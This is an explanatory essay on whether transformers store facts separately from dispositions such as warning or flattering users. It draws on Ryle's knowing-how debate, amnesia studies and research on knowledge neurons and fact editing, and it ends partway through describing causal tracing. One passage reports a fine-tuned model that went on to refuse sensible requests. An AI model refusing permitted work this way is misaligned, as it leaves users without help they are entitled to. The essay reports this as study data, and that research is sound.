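# Whether neural networks separate factual knowledge from behavioral dispositions

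## What would it mean for a network to separate facts from dispositions?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to produce text. It holds a great deal of information about the world, and it also has regular ways of behaving toward its users. The drug warfarin, for instance, prevents blood clots but can cause dangerous bleeding in people who also take aspirin. One model answers correctly whenever a user asks whether the two are safe together, so it has the knowledge in the sense that it can give the right answer. Another model tends to warn people, and it brings up aspirin unprompted when a user mentions a warfarin prescription and a headache. A model can have the knowledge without this habit of warning, and a model that attached a warning to every medicine, even vitamin tablets, would have the habit with very little knowledge.

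In conversation, it is easy to distinguish knowing about a danger from tending to warn about it, but it is harder to tell whether the two are separate inside the network. Researchers can change or remove a single fact through a small change to the network, and developers would like to do the same to tendencies such as flattering users. These methods may carry over if a network holds tendencies the way it holds facts. If it doesn't, they could delete a sentence the model recites but leave its behavior unchanged.

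A current model can know a fact and still seldom volunteer it. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) gave 41 models 19 mental-health cases, each written as a clinician's note, a relative's description and a patient's own message. One case was binge-eating disorder, for which the US regulator has approved a single drug, lisdexamfetamine. When the message ended with a question about medication, the models recommended the drug in 91% of answers to clinicians and 79% of answers to patients. When it ended with an open request for advice, they recommended it in 92% of answers to clinicians but only 18% of answers to patients. The patient's message was also more casual in style, so the figures do not isolate the effect of who was asking. But the models usually recommended the drug when the casual message asked about medication, so the open request changed whether they raised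 the drug rather than whether they could come up with it.

### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Ordinary software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses the distinction between the probabilities and the pick, because a different picking rule can make the same network look bland or adventurous. The company that runs a chatbot also places standing instructions ahead of the user's message. Some of what looks like a model's character therefore comes from outside the network.

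The network represents each token position as a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has two main parts. One, attention, moves information between positions. It scores how relevant each token so far is to the current position, turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and copies over a mix of information in those proportions. In "She takes warfarin, so for her headache she should avoid", attention lets "warfarin" influence the word after "avoid".

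The MLP layer, also called the feed-forward layer, then processes every position separately. With h for the vector at one position, the classic version computes

W₂ · f(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ are large grids of numbers (matrices), b₁ and b₂ are fixed offsets and f is a simple nonlinear function. Attention and the MLP layer both add their results to the vector and do not overwrite it, so the vector is a running total of everything that the blocks have contributed. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a rough division of labor in which attention routes information and MLP layers transform it and often retrieve facts. On one account, a fact in an MLP layer is a key-value association, a stored pairing in which an input pattern triggers an output pattern.

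The numbers in the matrices are the network's weights, which stay fixed once training ends. The vectors are activations, which the network computes afresh for each text. If the model can produce a fact about warfarin in a new conversation without looking it up, the fact must come from the weights. If a user mentions having a headache, that information is held only in the activations.

Activations can carry information that never reaches the answer. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 medical cases, 144 of them hazardous, to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from 2024. Its written answers flagged 45% of the hazards. The researchers then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell hazardous cases from harmless ones using the model's activations. Given one case of each sort, the probe ranked the hazardous one higher 98.2% of the time. The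 contrast is smaller than these figures suggest, because physicians had written 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that only recognized the source of a case would score about 83%. A probe also shows only that information is present, and the network may not use it. When Basu and colleagues pushed the activations in the direction that separated detected hazards from missed ones, the best setting corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had detected.

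In pretraining, the network predicts the next token across an enormous collection of text, and after each batch a training program adjusts the weights to make the tokens that came next more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably behave as an assistant. Post-training turns it into an assistant, using sample answers and scores that reflect which answers people prefer. According to Lin, post-training alters the same weights that encode the model's knowledge and skills, so the popular picture of it as a removable filter around a neutral core is wrong.

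Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation. It freezes each original weight matrix and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-16 correction to it has 131,072. Researchers like LoRA for experiments on behavior because they can switch the correction on and off. That separation comes from the training method, so it is no evidence that an ordinary network stores new dispositions separately from facts it had already learned.

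### Fact, skill and disposition

A fact, or piece of declarative knowledge, is information that someone can state as true or false, such as which city is a country's capital. A skill, or capability, is what a model can do when it tries or when a user asks, such as tracing a path through a graph. A disposition, or propensity, is what a model tends to do in a given kind of situation, out of the things it can do.

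Describing what a network has learned takes at least three terms: facts, skills and dispositions. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle contrasted knowing that something is so with knowing how to do something. Know-how covers skills, but a tendency to flatter is not a skill. Almost any chat model can write a gushing review of a bad poem on request, and a model that never gushes over a user's bad poem when the user wants an honest opinion has not lost that ability.

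The tendency to add warnings can also fall as models become more capable, which would be surprising if it were just another skill. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) reports that the one 2022 model tested said it was not a medical professional in 26.3% of its answers to medical questions, while the 2025 models did so in 0.97%. Among models that interpreted medical images, those with more accurate diagnoses gave fewer such disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). These comparisons are between different companies' products, so they cannot show that accuracy itself caused the decline.

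Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference into mathematics. Test designers commonly write the chance of success on a task as

P = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the test taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply the odds change, and σ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a propensity, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply a rising curve by a falling one,

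P = A · σ(a(θ − b_low)) · σ(a(b_high − θ))

with A as a scaling factor, so that success peaks inside a band and drops off on both sides. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average the options pay $10, $15 and $5. A reckless chooser takes the long shot and an overcautious one takes the $10, though both may be perfectly able to do the sums.

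In experiments with six families of models, the researchers raised or lowered the models' propensities and estimated them from one benchmark. These estimates predicted behavior on held-out tasks, and propensities and capabilities together predicted it better than either did alone. This is good evidence that propensities and capabilities are different quantities, but not that the network represents them separately, since a model with no separate mechanisms for the two could produce the same results.

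The phrase "in a given kind of situation" matters in the definition because a percentage for a disposition means little without a description of the situations in which it was measured. Sharma and colleagues found disclaimers in 80.7% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to mental-health questions. Flathers and colleagues audited a model of the same name and found them in 4% of its answers to clinicians, 24% to caregivers and 12% to patients. The two teams used different questions and ways of counting, and possibly different versions of the model.

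A model may also omit a warning because it lacks the relevant fact, rather than because it lacks a tendency to warn. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, checked Wikipedia articles and PubMed abstracts for 574 drugs and found that the texts name a drug's benefits about twice as often as the conditions under which someone must avoid it. Language models show the same imbalance. When given a passage that contains the answer, they handle the safety facts as well as they handle the benefits, which suggests that the imbalance comes from missing knowledge.

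A model may also have the knowledge but fail to show it on a particular test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction in linguistics between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, its expression on one occasion. A base model may be unable to answer in the format a test requires, yet give the correct completion a higher probability than the wrong one. It makes sense to attribute a missing answer to a disposition only after checking that the model has both the fact and the skill to express it.

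*GrandGuard* (2026), a benchmark of chatbot safety for older users, does part of this check by comparing how models judge risky prompts with how they respond to them. When asked to judge, most models labeled at least 60% of the prompts as unsafe for older adults. The share of safe responses ranged from 22.6% to 89.8% across models, and the gap between the two rates reached 50 percentage points. The Claude Sonnet models, however, responded safely more often than they labeled prompts unsafe.

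### Place, form and independence

A network could separate facts from dispositions in three senses.

Separation in place is the most literal kind. Facts and dispositions are separate in this sense if they depend on different weights, so that a researcher could point to one part of the network for the knowledge that warfarin is dangerous and to another for the habit of giving warnings.

Facts and dispositions are separate in form if the network uses different kinds of computation for them. It might handle the fact as a lookup, with one entry for each drug, and the disposition as a general rule that applies to any topic. This difference doesn't depend on where the weights for each are located.

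Independence means that training or editing can change a network's dispositions without changing its factual knowledge, or change its factual knowledge without changing its dispositions. One of these changes may be possible even if the other is not.

Each answer that follows is judged by the tests of place, form and independence, and a network can pass one and fail another. In a hypothetical network with only two weights, u and v, the probability of giving the right answer about warfarin and aspirin rises with the sum u + v, and the probability of warning people unasked rises with the difference u − v. If u is 3 and v is 1, the sum is 4 and the difference is 2. This network fails the test of place because both weights serve both purposes. It also fails the test of form because the fact and the disposition are both simple combinations of the same two numbers. But it passes the test of independence,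 because a developer can change both weights to 2, which lowers the difference to 0 and keeps the sum at 4. The network then gives fewer unasked warnings and is as likely as before to answer correctly. A researcher who set u to zero in the original network would see the sum fall to 1 and the difference to −1, and might conclude that nothing in the network is separable.

A larger network might have an early block that lists dangerous drugs one by one and a later block that adds a warning whenever the activations signal danger. It would use different weights and different computations for facts and warnings, so it would meet the criteria of place and form. Independence would hold in only one direction, because a developer could delete the warning rule and keep the facts, but deleting the entry for warfarin would also end the warnings about warfarin. If the rule were replaced with a second list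 that paired each drug name directly with a warning, each list could change without the other, but the disposition would then be a set of stored associations, the same form as the facts.

These cases help with an apparent contradiction about real models. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) defines alignment training as work on a model's disposition and style rather than its factual knowledge or core abilities. Lin holds that post-training rewrites the same weights that encode knowledge. The definition assumes that dispositions can change independently of knowledge, while Lin's claim is about where the changes occur. The two-weight network shows how both could be right.

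*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that bears on independence. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini could match brand names of drugs to generic names almost perfectly, so they had the information that Tylenol and acetaminophen are the same drug. Yet when asked for text that treated two names for one drug as two different drugs, they complied 50 times out of 50. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 300 such requests, each paired with a clear refusal. On cancer drugs absent from the training examples, its refusals rose from 12 in 100 to 100 in 100, while its scores on ten tests of general and medical ability barely changed.

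This result supports independence in one direction, with some reservations. Broad tests can miss the loss of particular facts. The new tendency to refuse also spread to sensible requests, and the fine-tuned model complied with only 15 of 20. Some changes in behavior didn't require new weights. A prompt that gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o permission to refuse and reminded them to recall the facts raised correct refusals to 47 out of 50. Chen and colleagues compared answers without looking inside the networks, so their result doesn't show whether facts and dispositions are stored in different places or in different forms.

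## Are knowing that and knowing how different in kind?

In his lecture *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946) and his book *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued against the idea that acting intelligently consists in consulting the right facts and then acting on them. He called people who held this idea intellectualists. In their view, a chef's cooking is intelligent because he recites the recipe to himself first. Most later argument about whether knowing that and knowing how are two kinds of knowledge starts from these two works.

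### The regress

Ryle's main argument assumes that the intellectualists are right and derives a result that nobody can accept:

1. An act is intelligent only if the agent first considers a suitable statement about how to act.
2. Considering a statement is itself an act, and people do it well or badly.
3. So the considering is intelligent only if the agent has already considered a suitable statement about what to consider.
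4. The same goes for that earlier act, and for the one before it, without end.

If every intelligent act first required calling a maxim to mind, no intelligent act could ever begin. Ryle compares this to a world where nobody could get a loan because nobody has money. His example in the book is a man about to swim out to someone who is drowning. If the man acts sensibly because he calls a moral maxim to mind, something must explain why he thought of that maxim and not a cooking recipe. A further maxim about which maxims to think of would need the same explanation.

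A similar difficulty arises once the statement has come to mind, because a general maxim doesn't settle how to apply it to the case at hand. Ryle describes a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactic he can think of. The opponent memorizes them and can recite them on demand, but he may still play badly because he can't see which one the position calls for. Telling him which one only gives him another sentence to apply.

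Ryle borrows an example from Lewis Carroll in which a pupil understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but can't see that the conclusion follows. His teacher adds a premise: if the first premises are true, so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts this too but still can't see that the conclusion follows, and adding more premises like it doesn't help. Ryle concludes that knowing a rule of inference is being able to move from some facts to others, not knowing an additional fact.

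The usual reply is that people can use a fact without consulting it. The philosopher Carl Ginet pointed out that someone leaving a room acts on the knowledge that turning the knob and pushing will open the door, without putting it into words even silently. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reconstructs it, the regress also needs the premise that whatever people do, they use knowledge of how to do it. That premise fails for unintentional actions. A clumsy man who trips isn't using knowledge of how to trip, though a clown who trips on purpose is. If a driver simply notices a red light and brakes, she performed no prior act of calling the fact to mind, so the regress stops at the first step.

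This defeats the argument as Ryle first stated it, but a repaired version is harder to answer. Using the right fact at the right moment can be intelligent without being deliberate, as when a driver remembers to check her blind spot. If all intelligent performance needs know-how, and all know-how is knowledge of facts, the regress starts again. An intellectualist can say that a well-timed use of a fact is only evidence of know-how and isn't guided by it, just as tree rings are evidence of a tree's age. Julia Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, objects to such replies. If some mechanism triggers the right fact at the right time, she argues, its success is what the intellectualist set out to explain.

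Jason Stanley, a leading modern intellectualist, replies that if using a fact takes know-how, then using know-how should take more know-how, so Ryle faces the same regress. That seems right to me as far as it goes, and the argument favors neither side by much. Both sides need some state that shapes action directly, with nothing further to consult. A transformer has one, since its matrices multiply the activations and no step looks up instructions for multiplying. The regress therefore gives no reason to think that a network's skills can't be stored facts, though it does rule out a network that consists only of stored statements, with nothing that applies them.

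### Skills, habits and the word "know"

Ryle's account begins with dispositions. Glass is brittle because it would shatter if something struck it, and this is true even if nothing ever strikes it. He counts skills, habits and character traits as dispositions, so his sense of the word is broader than a tendency among the things a model can do. A smoker's habit shows itself in only one kind of action, but other dispositions show themselves in endlessly varied ways. Ryle remarks that Jane Austen had to put the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice* in a thousand different situations to convey her particular kind of pride.

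Knowing how is of the varied sort, and this is where Ryle separates skill from habit. A recruit learns to slope arms by drill, going through identical motions until he could do them in his sleep. He learns to shoot and to read maps by training, in which criticism and example develop his own judgment. In a pure habit each performance copies the last one. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark adjusts every step to the one before and is still learning as he goes. (In a chat model, any such adjustment has to happen in the activations.)

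One success can't show whether someone has skill or was lucky. If a soldier hits the bull's-eye, Ryle would look at whether he gets near it again when the wind strengthens and the target moves, and whether he can advise the man beside him. A drunkard may make the one chess move that wrecks his opponent's plan, but he can't explain it, and most of his other moves break the rules.

Ryle applies the same standard to facts. Suppose a man once found out the distance from Oxford to Henley and can still recite it from a list. If he is told how far Nettlebed is from Henley but can't work out how far Nettlebed is from Oxford, Ryle would say that he no longer knows the distance. Ryle calls merely being able to recite a fact "museum-possession" of knowledge, as opposed to "workshop-possession", and he concludes that knowing that something is so presupposes knowing how to use it. So "know" is a dispositional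 word in both uses, though Ryle still sees differences between them, since skill at chess comes in degrees while a boy either knows that Sussex is an English county or doesn't.

A later chapter of *The Concept of Mind* also distinguishes capacities from tendencies. A dog that tends to howl at the moon must be able to howl, but many dogs can howl without tending to. Ryle classes "know" as a capacity verb, for being equipped to get something right, and "believe" as a tendency verb. Someone who believes that the ice is thin tends to say so, object when others deny it, draw conclusions from it, skate warily, shudder and warn other skaters. Ryle adds that someone who knows that the ice is thin will do these things too if he also cares whether it is.

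Longworth (2025), in *Knowledge as a Capacity*, reads Ryle as holding that knowledge is a capacity to act in the light of the facts. He uses an example from Jennifer Hornsby to show how this differs from belief. To keep Edmund off the middle of a pond, a friend tells him that the ice there is thin, with no idea whether it is. By chance it is thin. Edmund keeps to the edge because he believes the ice is thin, but not because it is thin, since the state of the ice had no influence on what his friend told him.

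The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel treats belief as a disposition: to believe something is to fit, closely enough, a stereotype of what such a believer would typically say, do, feel and infer. The fit can be partial, so some cases fall between believing and not believing. The chatbots that recommended lisdexamfetamine when patients asked about medication, but seldom when they asked for general advice, look like such a case. They know about the drug in Ryle's capacity sense of "know", since they can get the answer right.

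A familiar weakness of dispositional theories, which Ryle partly concedes in his clause about caring, is that no particular behavior follows from a belief alone. A man who believes the ice is thin but wants his rivals to drown won't warn anyone. So someone's failure to warn others is weak evidence that they don't believe the ice is thin.

### Can knowing how be a kind of knowing that?

For decades most philosophers took Ryle's distinction for granted. Kent Bach, writing in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, suspected that many had confused knowing how to do something with being able to do it. A person can be able to do something without knowing how to do it. In Katherine Hawley's example, Susie smokes to annoy Joe. Joe doesn't mind smoke, but whenever Susie smokes she taps on the packet without noticing, and the tapping annoys him. She reliably annoys him when she tries to, but she doesn't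 know how to annoy him.

Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, reopened the question by arguing that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. They note that "Mary knows how to swim" has the same grammar as "Mary knows where her piano is" and "Mary knows what to do in an emergency". On the standard theory of such sentences, each is true when Mary knows a proposition that answers the question inside it. She knows where the piano is if she knows, for instance, that it is in the hall. Likewise, she knows how to swim if there is some way of swimming that she knows is a way for her to swim.

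An obvious objection is that this account seems to make know-how too easy to acquire. A swimming instructor points at a swimmer and truly tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner now knows a proposition of the right form but still doesn't know how to swim. Stanley and Williamson answer that the beginner knows the proposition under the wrong guise. Knowing how to swim means grasping the way of swimming under a "practical mode of presentation", and the beginner, who has only watched, grasps it as an observer.

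Critics complain that the phrase "practical mode of presentation" is obscure, or that it reintroduces know-how under another name. Carlotta Pavese has tried to make it precise by comparing such a mode to a computer program. A program breaks a task into the smallest steps that a system can already carry out, so a system that represents a task this way is able to do it. This answers the swimming example, but it leaves the intellectualist with two ways of holding a proposition, only one of which brings the ability with it, and that is close to the difference Ryle began with.

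Other objections concern the linguistic evidence. French and Italian speakers can say that someone "knows to swim", with no question word, and Russian has a verb for know-how that never takes a question or a that-clause. Intellectualists reply that a good translation preserves meaning, so if the English sentence is about a proposition, the Russian one is too. This reply works only if the English sentence has a single meaning, which their opponents dispute. Noë (2005) argues in *Against intellectualism* that Stanley and Williamson give no reason to take their proposal seriously. He is among those who think they rely too much on how people talk and too little on the sciences of the mind.

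Intellectualists also have an argument that doesn't depend on grammar. Someone who defuses a bomb by cutting the right wire at random hasn't defused it intentionally, and the natural explanation is that he didn't know it was the wire to cut. If intentional action always requires knowledge of the means, and people know how to do whatever they do intentionally, then every intentional act involves both knowing how and knowing facts about the means. Intellectualists explain this by saying that the two are the same thing. But they could occur together without being the same, and some philosophers deny that intentional action requires such knowledge, since a man recovering from paralysis may try to clench his fist and succeed without believing that he can.

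The fact that skills come in degrees, while knowledge of a single fact does not, proves less than Ryle thought. A person can partly know who came to a party by knowing that some of the guests were there and not knowing about others. Knowing how to play chess could be partial in the same way if it consists of many pieces of factual knowledge.

### Can knowing that be a kind of knowing how?

Piccinini and Hetherington, in *Knowing That as Knowing How*, argue for the reverse reduction, which they call practicalism. On their definition, to know that P is to know how to do four things, and to have exercised that know-how:

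- represent that P;
- ground the representation in the fact that P;
- use the representation to guide action when needed;
- store traces of it.

Grounding is meant to keep knowledge tied to truth. A man may be able to recognize that his dog is in front of him, but he can't exercise that ability when the dog is elsewhere, so he has only the means of coming to know that it is in front of him. Piccinini and Hetherington don't require a stored trace to resemble a sentence. It may be a pattern of connection weights in a neural network that brings the representation back under suitable conditions. The condition about guiding action also matters for language models. A probe of Qwen 2.5 7B's activations could pick out medical hazards that the model's answers failed to flag. By this definition, information that a probe can read but the network can't use isn't yet knowledge.

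Piccinini and Hetherington concede that definitions alone can't settle which reduction is right. They put the two side by side in shortened form:

- A knows how to X if and only if A knows that W is a way to X.
- A knows that P if and only if A knows how to represent accurately that P.

One rule turns "A knows how to X" into "A knows that W is a way to X". A second rule turns that into "A knows how to represent accurately that W is a way to X", to which the first rule applies again, and so on forever. People can describe any knower in terms of either knowing how or knowing that. Piccinini and Hetherington conclude that the way to escape this regress is to study the mechanisms by which knowledge works.

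An opponent can still object to the word "represent" in the reduction of knowing that to knowing how. The ability to represent that Paris is the capital of France and the ability to represent that Rome is the capital of Italy may differ only in which fact they concern. If so, we need the facts to tell the abilities apart, and it isn't clear that the reduction has eliminated the facts.

### Two kinds of memory in people

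Psychologists have looked for mechanisms by studying patients with brain damage. The best known is HM, who lost most of his hippocampus and some neighboring tissue in surgery for epilepsy and could no longer form new memories of facts or events. Yet he improved over ten trials at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror.

In 1980 Neal Cohen and Larry Squire reported a similar result for amnesic patients who practiced reading words in mirror-reversed print. The patients sped up at the same rate as people without amnesia and kept the skill for at least three months, although they remembered the words and the sessions poorly. Cohen and Squire used Ryle's terms to describe the result as a loss of "knowing that" which spared "knowing how".

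In response to the case of HM, intellectualists point out that someone had to tell him what the task was before each trial, and that he couldn't have set about it on purpose without that reminder. They conclude that his skill drew on knowledge of facts as well as on what he retained from practice. Many of them accept that know-how has a procedural part but deny that it is only procedural.

A result that runs in only one direction might also reflect a difference in difficulty. Mirror reading might just be less demanding than recalling the sessions, so a damaged memory system can still manage it. A second group of patients with the opposite pattern rules this out. Researchers call the two patterns together a double dissociation, in which damage to one part of the brain harms ability A more than ability B, while damage to another part harms B more than A.

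Barbara Knowlton, Jennifer Mangels and Squire reported a double dissociation in 1996. Participants saw cards with geometric shapes and guessed whether rain or sunshine would follow. Each card made one outcome more likely without guaranteeing it, so remembering a single trial was little help and people learned gradually. Amnesic patients learned as well as healthy volunteers but remembered the session poorly. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which disrupts the neostriatum, a structure deep in the brain, remembered the session normally but failed to learn the task. If learning the task and remembering the session differed only in difficulty, both groups should have failed at the same one.

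A double dissociation is evidence that two abilities depend unequally on two parts of a system, but it doesn't show that each ability has a part to itself. Suppose the strength of ability A is 2u + v and the strength of ability B is u + 2v, where u and v are two weights, both equal to 1. Both abilities start at 3. Setting u to zero leaves A at 1 and B at 2, and setting v to zero leaves A at 2 and B at 1. This is a double dissociation, even though both weights contribute to both abilities.

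The patient studies also address a narrower question than the one about networks. HM lost his memories of the few years before his operation and the ability to form new ones, but he kept older memories, so his case is mainly about how people acquire facts and less about where they store them. The studies compare memory for facts and events with skills and gradually learned habits. None tested whether a patient could lose a fact but keep a tendency such as warning or flattering people.

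### The same dispute in early AI

In the 1970s, AI researchers argued over whether to give programs their knowledge as facts or as procedures. Terry Winograd described the dispute in 1975 in terms that match Ryle's. The declarative approach gave a program a set of statements and a general method for reasoning with them, while the procedural approach put the program's knowledge in the instructions it ran.

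A declarative program can store the statement that warfarin is dangerous with aspirin once and use it to answer questions about either drug, or to infer that a drug that is safe with aspirin isn't warfarin. A programmer can correct the statement in one place. But the program needs a way to decide which of its thousands of statements matter now, which is the problem of Ryle's chess player. A procedural program might contain an instruction to print a warning whenever a warfarin prescription arrives for someone who takes aspirin. It acts at the right moment with no search, but it can't answer a question that its programmer didn't foresee. Winograd tried to combine the two approaches by attaching procedures to structured descriptions of things.

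Programmers could choose between the two forms because they wrote the knowledge in by hand. In a transformer, one training procedure sets all the weights, so experiments are needed to find out whether the trained network contains anything like the two forms.

### What each position would lead one to expect in a network

Ryle and the intellectualists wrote about people, so using their views to predict anything about transformers requires some extrapolation. Ryle might have refused to make such predictions. Small (2017), in *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How*, argues that Ryle's target was the idea that an inner cause of any sort makes behavior intelligent. On that reading, explaining intelligent behavior by an inner know-how module instead of an inner sentence would repeat the mistake.

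Many memory researchers treated Ryle's distinction as one between two systems. On that view, a network should pass all three tests. It would store facts and skills in different weights, look facts up but run skills as procedures, and training could change one without the other. But if Ryle is right that having a fact means being able to use it, a network could lose a fact and keep its skills, but could not lose the skills for using a fact and still have that fact.

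Whether a network stores facts and skills in different places doesn't bear on intellectualism, because a proposition could be stored anywhere. Whether it stores them in different forms matters more. But if know-how is a proposition in the form of a program, as in Pavese's version, we would expect a network to use lookups for facts and programs for skills, so finding this wouldn't refute intellectualism. Under the theory, a tendency to flatter isn't knowledge either, so a developer could remove the tendency without changing the knowledge.

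Practicalists should expect a network to fail the test of form, because on their view it would have no store of facts separate from its abilities to produce and use representations. They can still allow some independence, since a network could lose its ability to represent one fact about warfarin and keep its other abilities.

On a dispositional theory of belief, a model's factual beliefs can't be fully independent of its behavioral dispositions, because part of believing that something is dangerous is being disposed to warn people about it unprompted. On this view, if a model stopped giving these warnings but still answered direct questions about the danger correctly, it would believe in the danger less fully than before.

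These expectations differ if a researcher alters a network so that it completes "Taking aspirin with warfarin is" with "safe". On the two-system view, the network might still warn patients, because the habit of warning is stored elsewhere. A practicalist would ask whether the network still takes the danger into account in its other answers and, if it does, would say that it still knows the combination is dangerous, even though it no longer completes the sentence correctly. A dispositional theorist would measure the change in belief by the change in everything the network says and does about the two drugs.

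## How does a transformer store and recall a fact?

Most of the experiments behind the view that MLP layers store facts as key-value associations were done between 2020 and 2023, on models far smaller than today's. Later researchers have kept the general view but found that the details are more complicated.

### Keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write the MLP layer as

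FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V

This is the earlier formula, W₂ · f(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, in other symbols and without the offsets. Each row of K is a key. Multiplying the vector x by a key gives a number, which is large when x contains the pattern the key detects. The function f typically turns negative numbers into zero. Each key has a matching row of V, called its value. The layer's output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its key's number after f has been applied. A key and its value make up one neuron.

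Suppose the first number in x is 1 if the text has mentioned warfarin, the second is 1 if it has mentioned aspirin, and each is 0 otherwise. A neuron with the key (1, 1) and an offset of −1 produces 1 when the text has mentioned both drugs and 0 when it has mentioned only one. When it has mentioned neither, the result is −1, which f turns into 0. If the neuron's value raises the probability of "bleeding", the word becomes more likely only when the text has mentioned both drugs.

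According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), the transformer's designers pointed out in 2017 that this layer could be read as a key-value memory. Geva and colleagues later examined what the keys in a trained network respond to. They used a 16-layer model of Wikipedia text with 4,096 neurons in each MLP layer, and picked ten keys at random from every layer. For each key, they collected the 25 passages from the training text that activated it most. Graduate students then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the passages, and found at least one for every key. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes". Keys in the upper layers more often responded to a topic, such as television shows.

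The researchers then converted each value into a ranking of the vocabulary, using the matrix that turns the network's last vector into token probabilities. They checked whether the top token matched the one that followed the passage that most strongly activated the corresponding key. In the lower ten layers, the tokens almost never matched. In the upper layers, the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. One reason most values still failed the test is that neurons act together. A typical passage activated hundreds of neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every individual neuron.

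Barez and colleagues also explain that many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. A concept is then a direction in the activations, spread over many neurons. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealized example in which an MLP layer, at the token "Jordan", combines "Michael" and "Jordan" into a direction for Michael Jordan and then, through the weights leading out of that direction, adds what the model has learned about him. Individual neurons are still informative. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found them almost as easy to interpret as the output of sparse autoencoders, which researchers train separately to split activations into meaningful parts.

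MLP layers also store facts efficiently. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) summarizes several studies in which the number of facts a trained model could hold grew with its size as fast as theory allows, up to a constant factor.

### Knowledge neurons

If a fact is a key-value association, it should be possible to find the neurons involved. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, tried this with BERT, a 2018 model that fills in blanks, using prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __". They gave each neuron a score,

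Attr(w) = w̄ · ∫₀¹ (∂P(αw̄)/∂w) dα

where w̄ is the neuron's normal activation and P is the probability of the right answer. The integral adds up the neuron's effect as its activation rises from zero to normal. Since only one neuron varies, the score equals P(w̄) − P(0), the probability that the model would lose if the researchers switched off that neuron alone. They kept the neurons that scored highly across many wordings of the same fact, which removes neurons that respond to one particular phrasing.

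This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, out of 36,864. The number is small partly because Dai and colleagues adjusted their cutoff until the average fell between two and five. The overlaps are more informative. Two facts about the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts about different relations shared 0.09.

Switching off a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Changing neurons chosen only because they were highly active had almost no effect. The neurons for Dublin were much more active for a sentence that called Dublin the capital of Ireland than for one that called it the country's most iconic destination, so they responded to more than the two names.

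Dai and colleagues then tried to rewrite facts by changing these neurons' values, subtracting the vector for the old answer and adding eight times the vector for a new one. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34% of cases, compared with none when they changed random neurons. To erase a whole relation, they set the values of 20 neurons to zero. They measured the effect with perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns less probability to the correct text. Erasing places of birth roughly doubled the model's perplexity on that relation and raised it by about 1% on others.

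A 29% drop leaves most of the probability in place, so these neurons contribute to a fact but don't contain all of it. Later critics have questioned whether they hold knowledge at all. Some evidence suggests that they matter beyond the sentences used to find them. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) tested questions that combine two facts, such as who chairs the company that makes the Holden Caprice. The researchers used simple questions to find the neurons for each fact, then switched those neurons off while the model answered the combined question. In Llama 3 8B, 92% of the previously correct answers became wrong, compared with 4% when they switched off the same number of random neurons. The effect was less specific in Llama 2 7B, where the figures were 64% and 26%.

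This sort of test comes close to Ryle's standard for knowing a fact, which is being able to use it and not just recite it. The Llama models had to use the fact that General Motors makes the Holden Caprice to reach another fact. Their answers depended on the same neurons as reciting the first fact did.

### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where a fact enters the computation. Their method, causal tracing, runs the network three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

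1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so that the model can no longer tell what the sentence is about and usually gets it wrong.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one saved activation. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carries information that matters to the answer.

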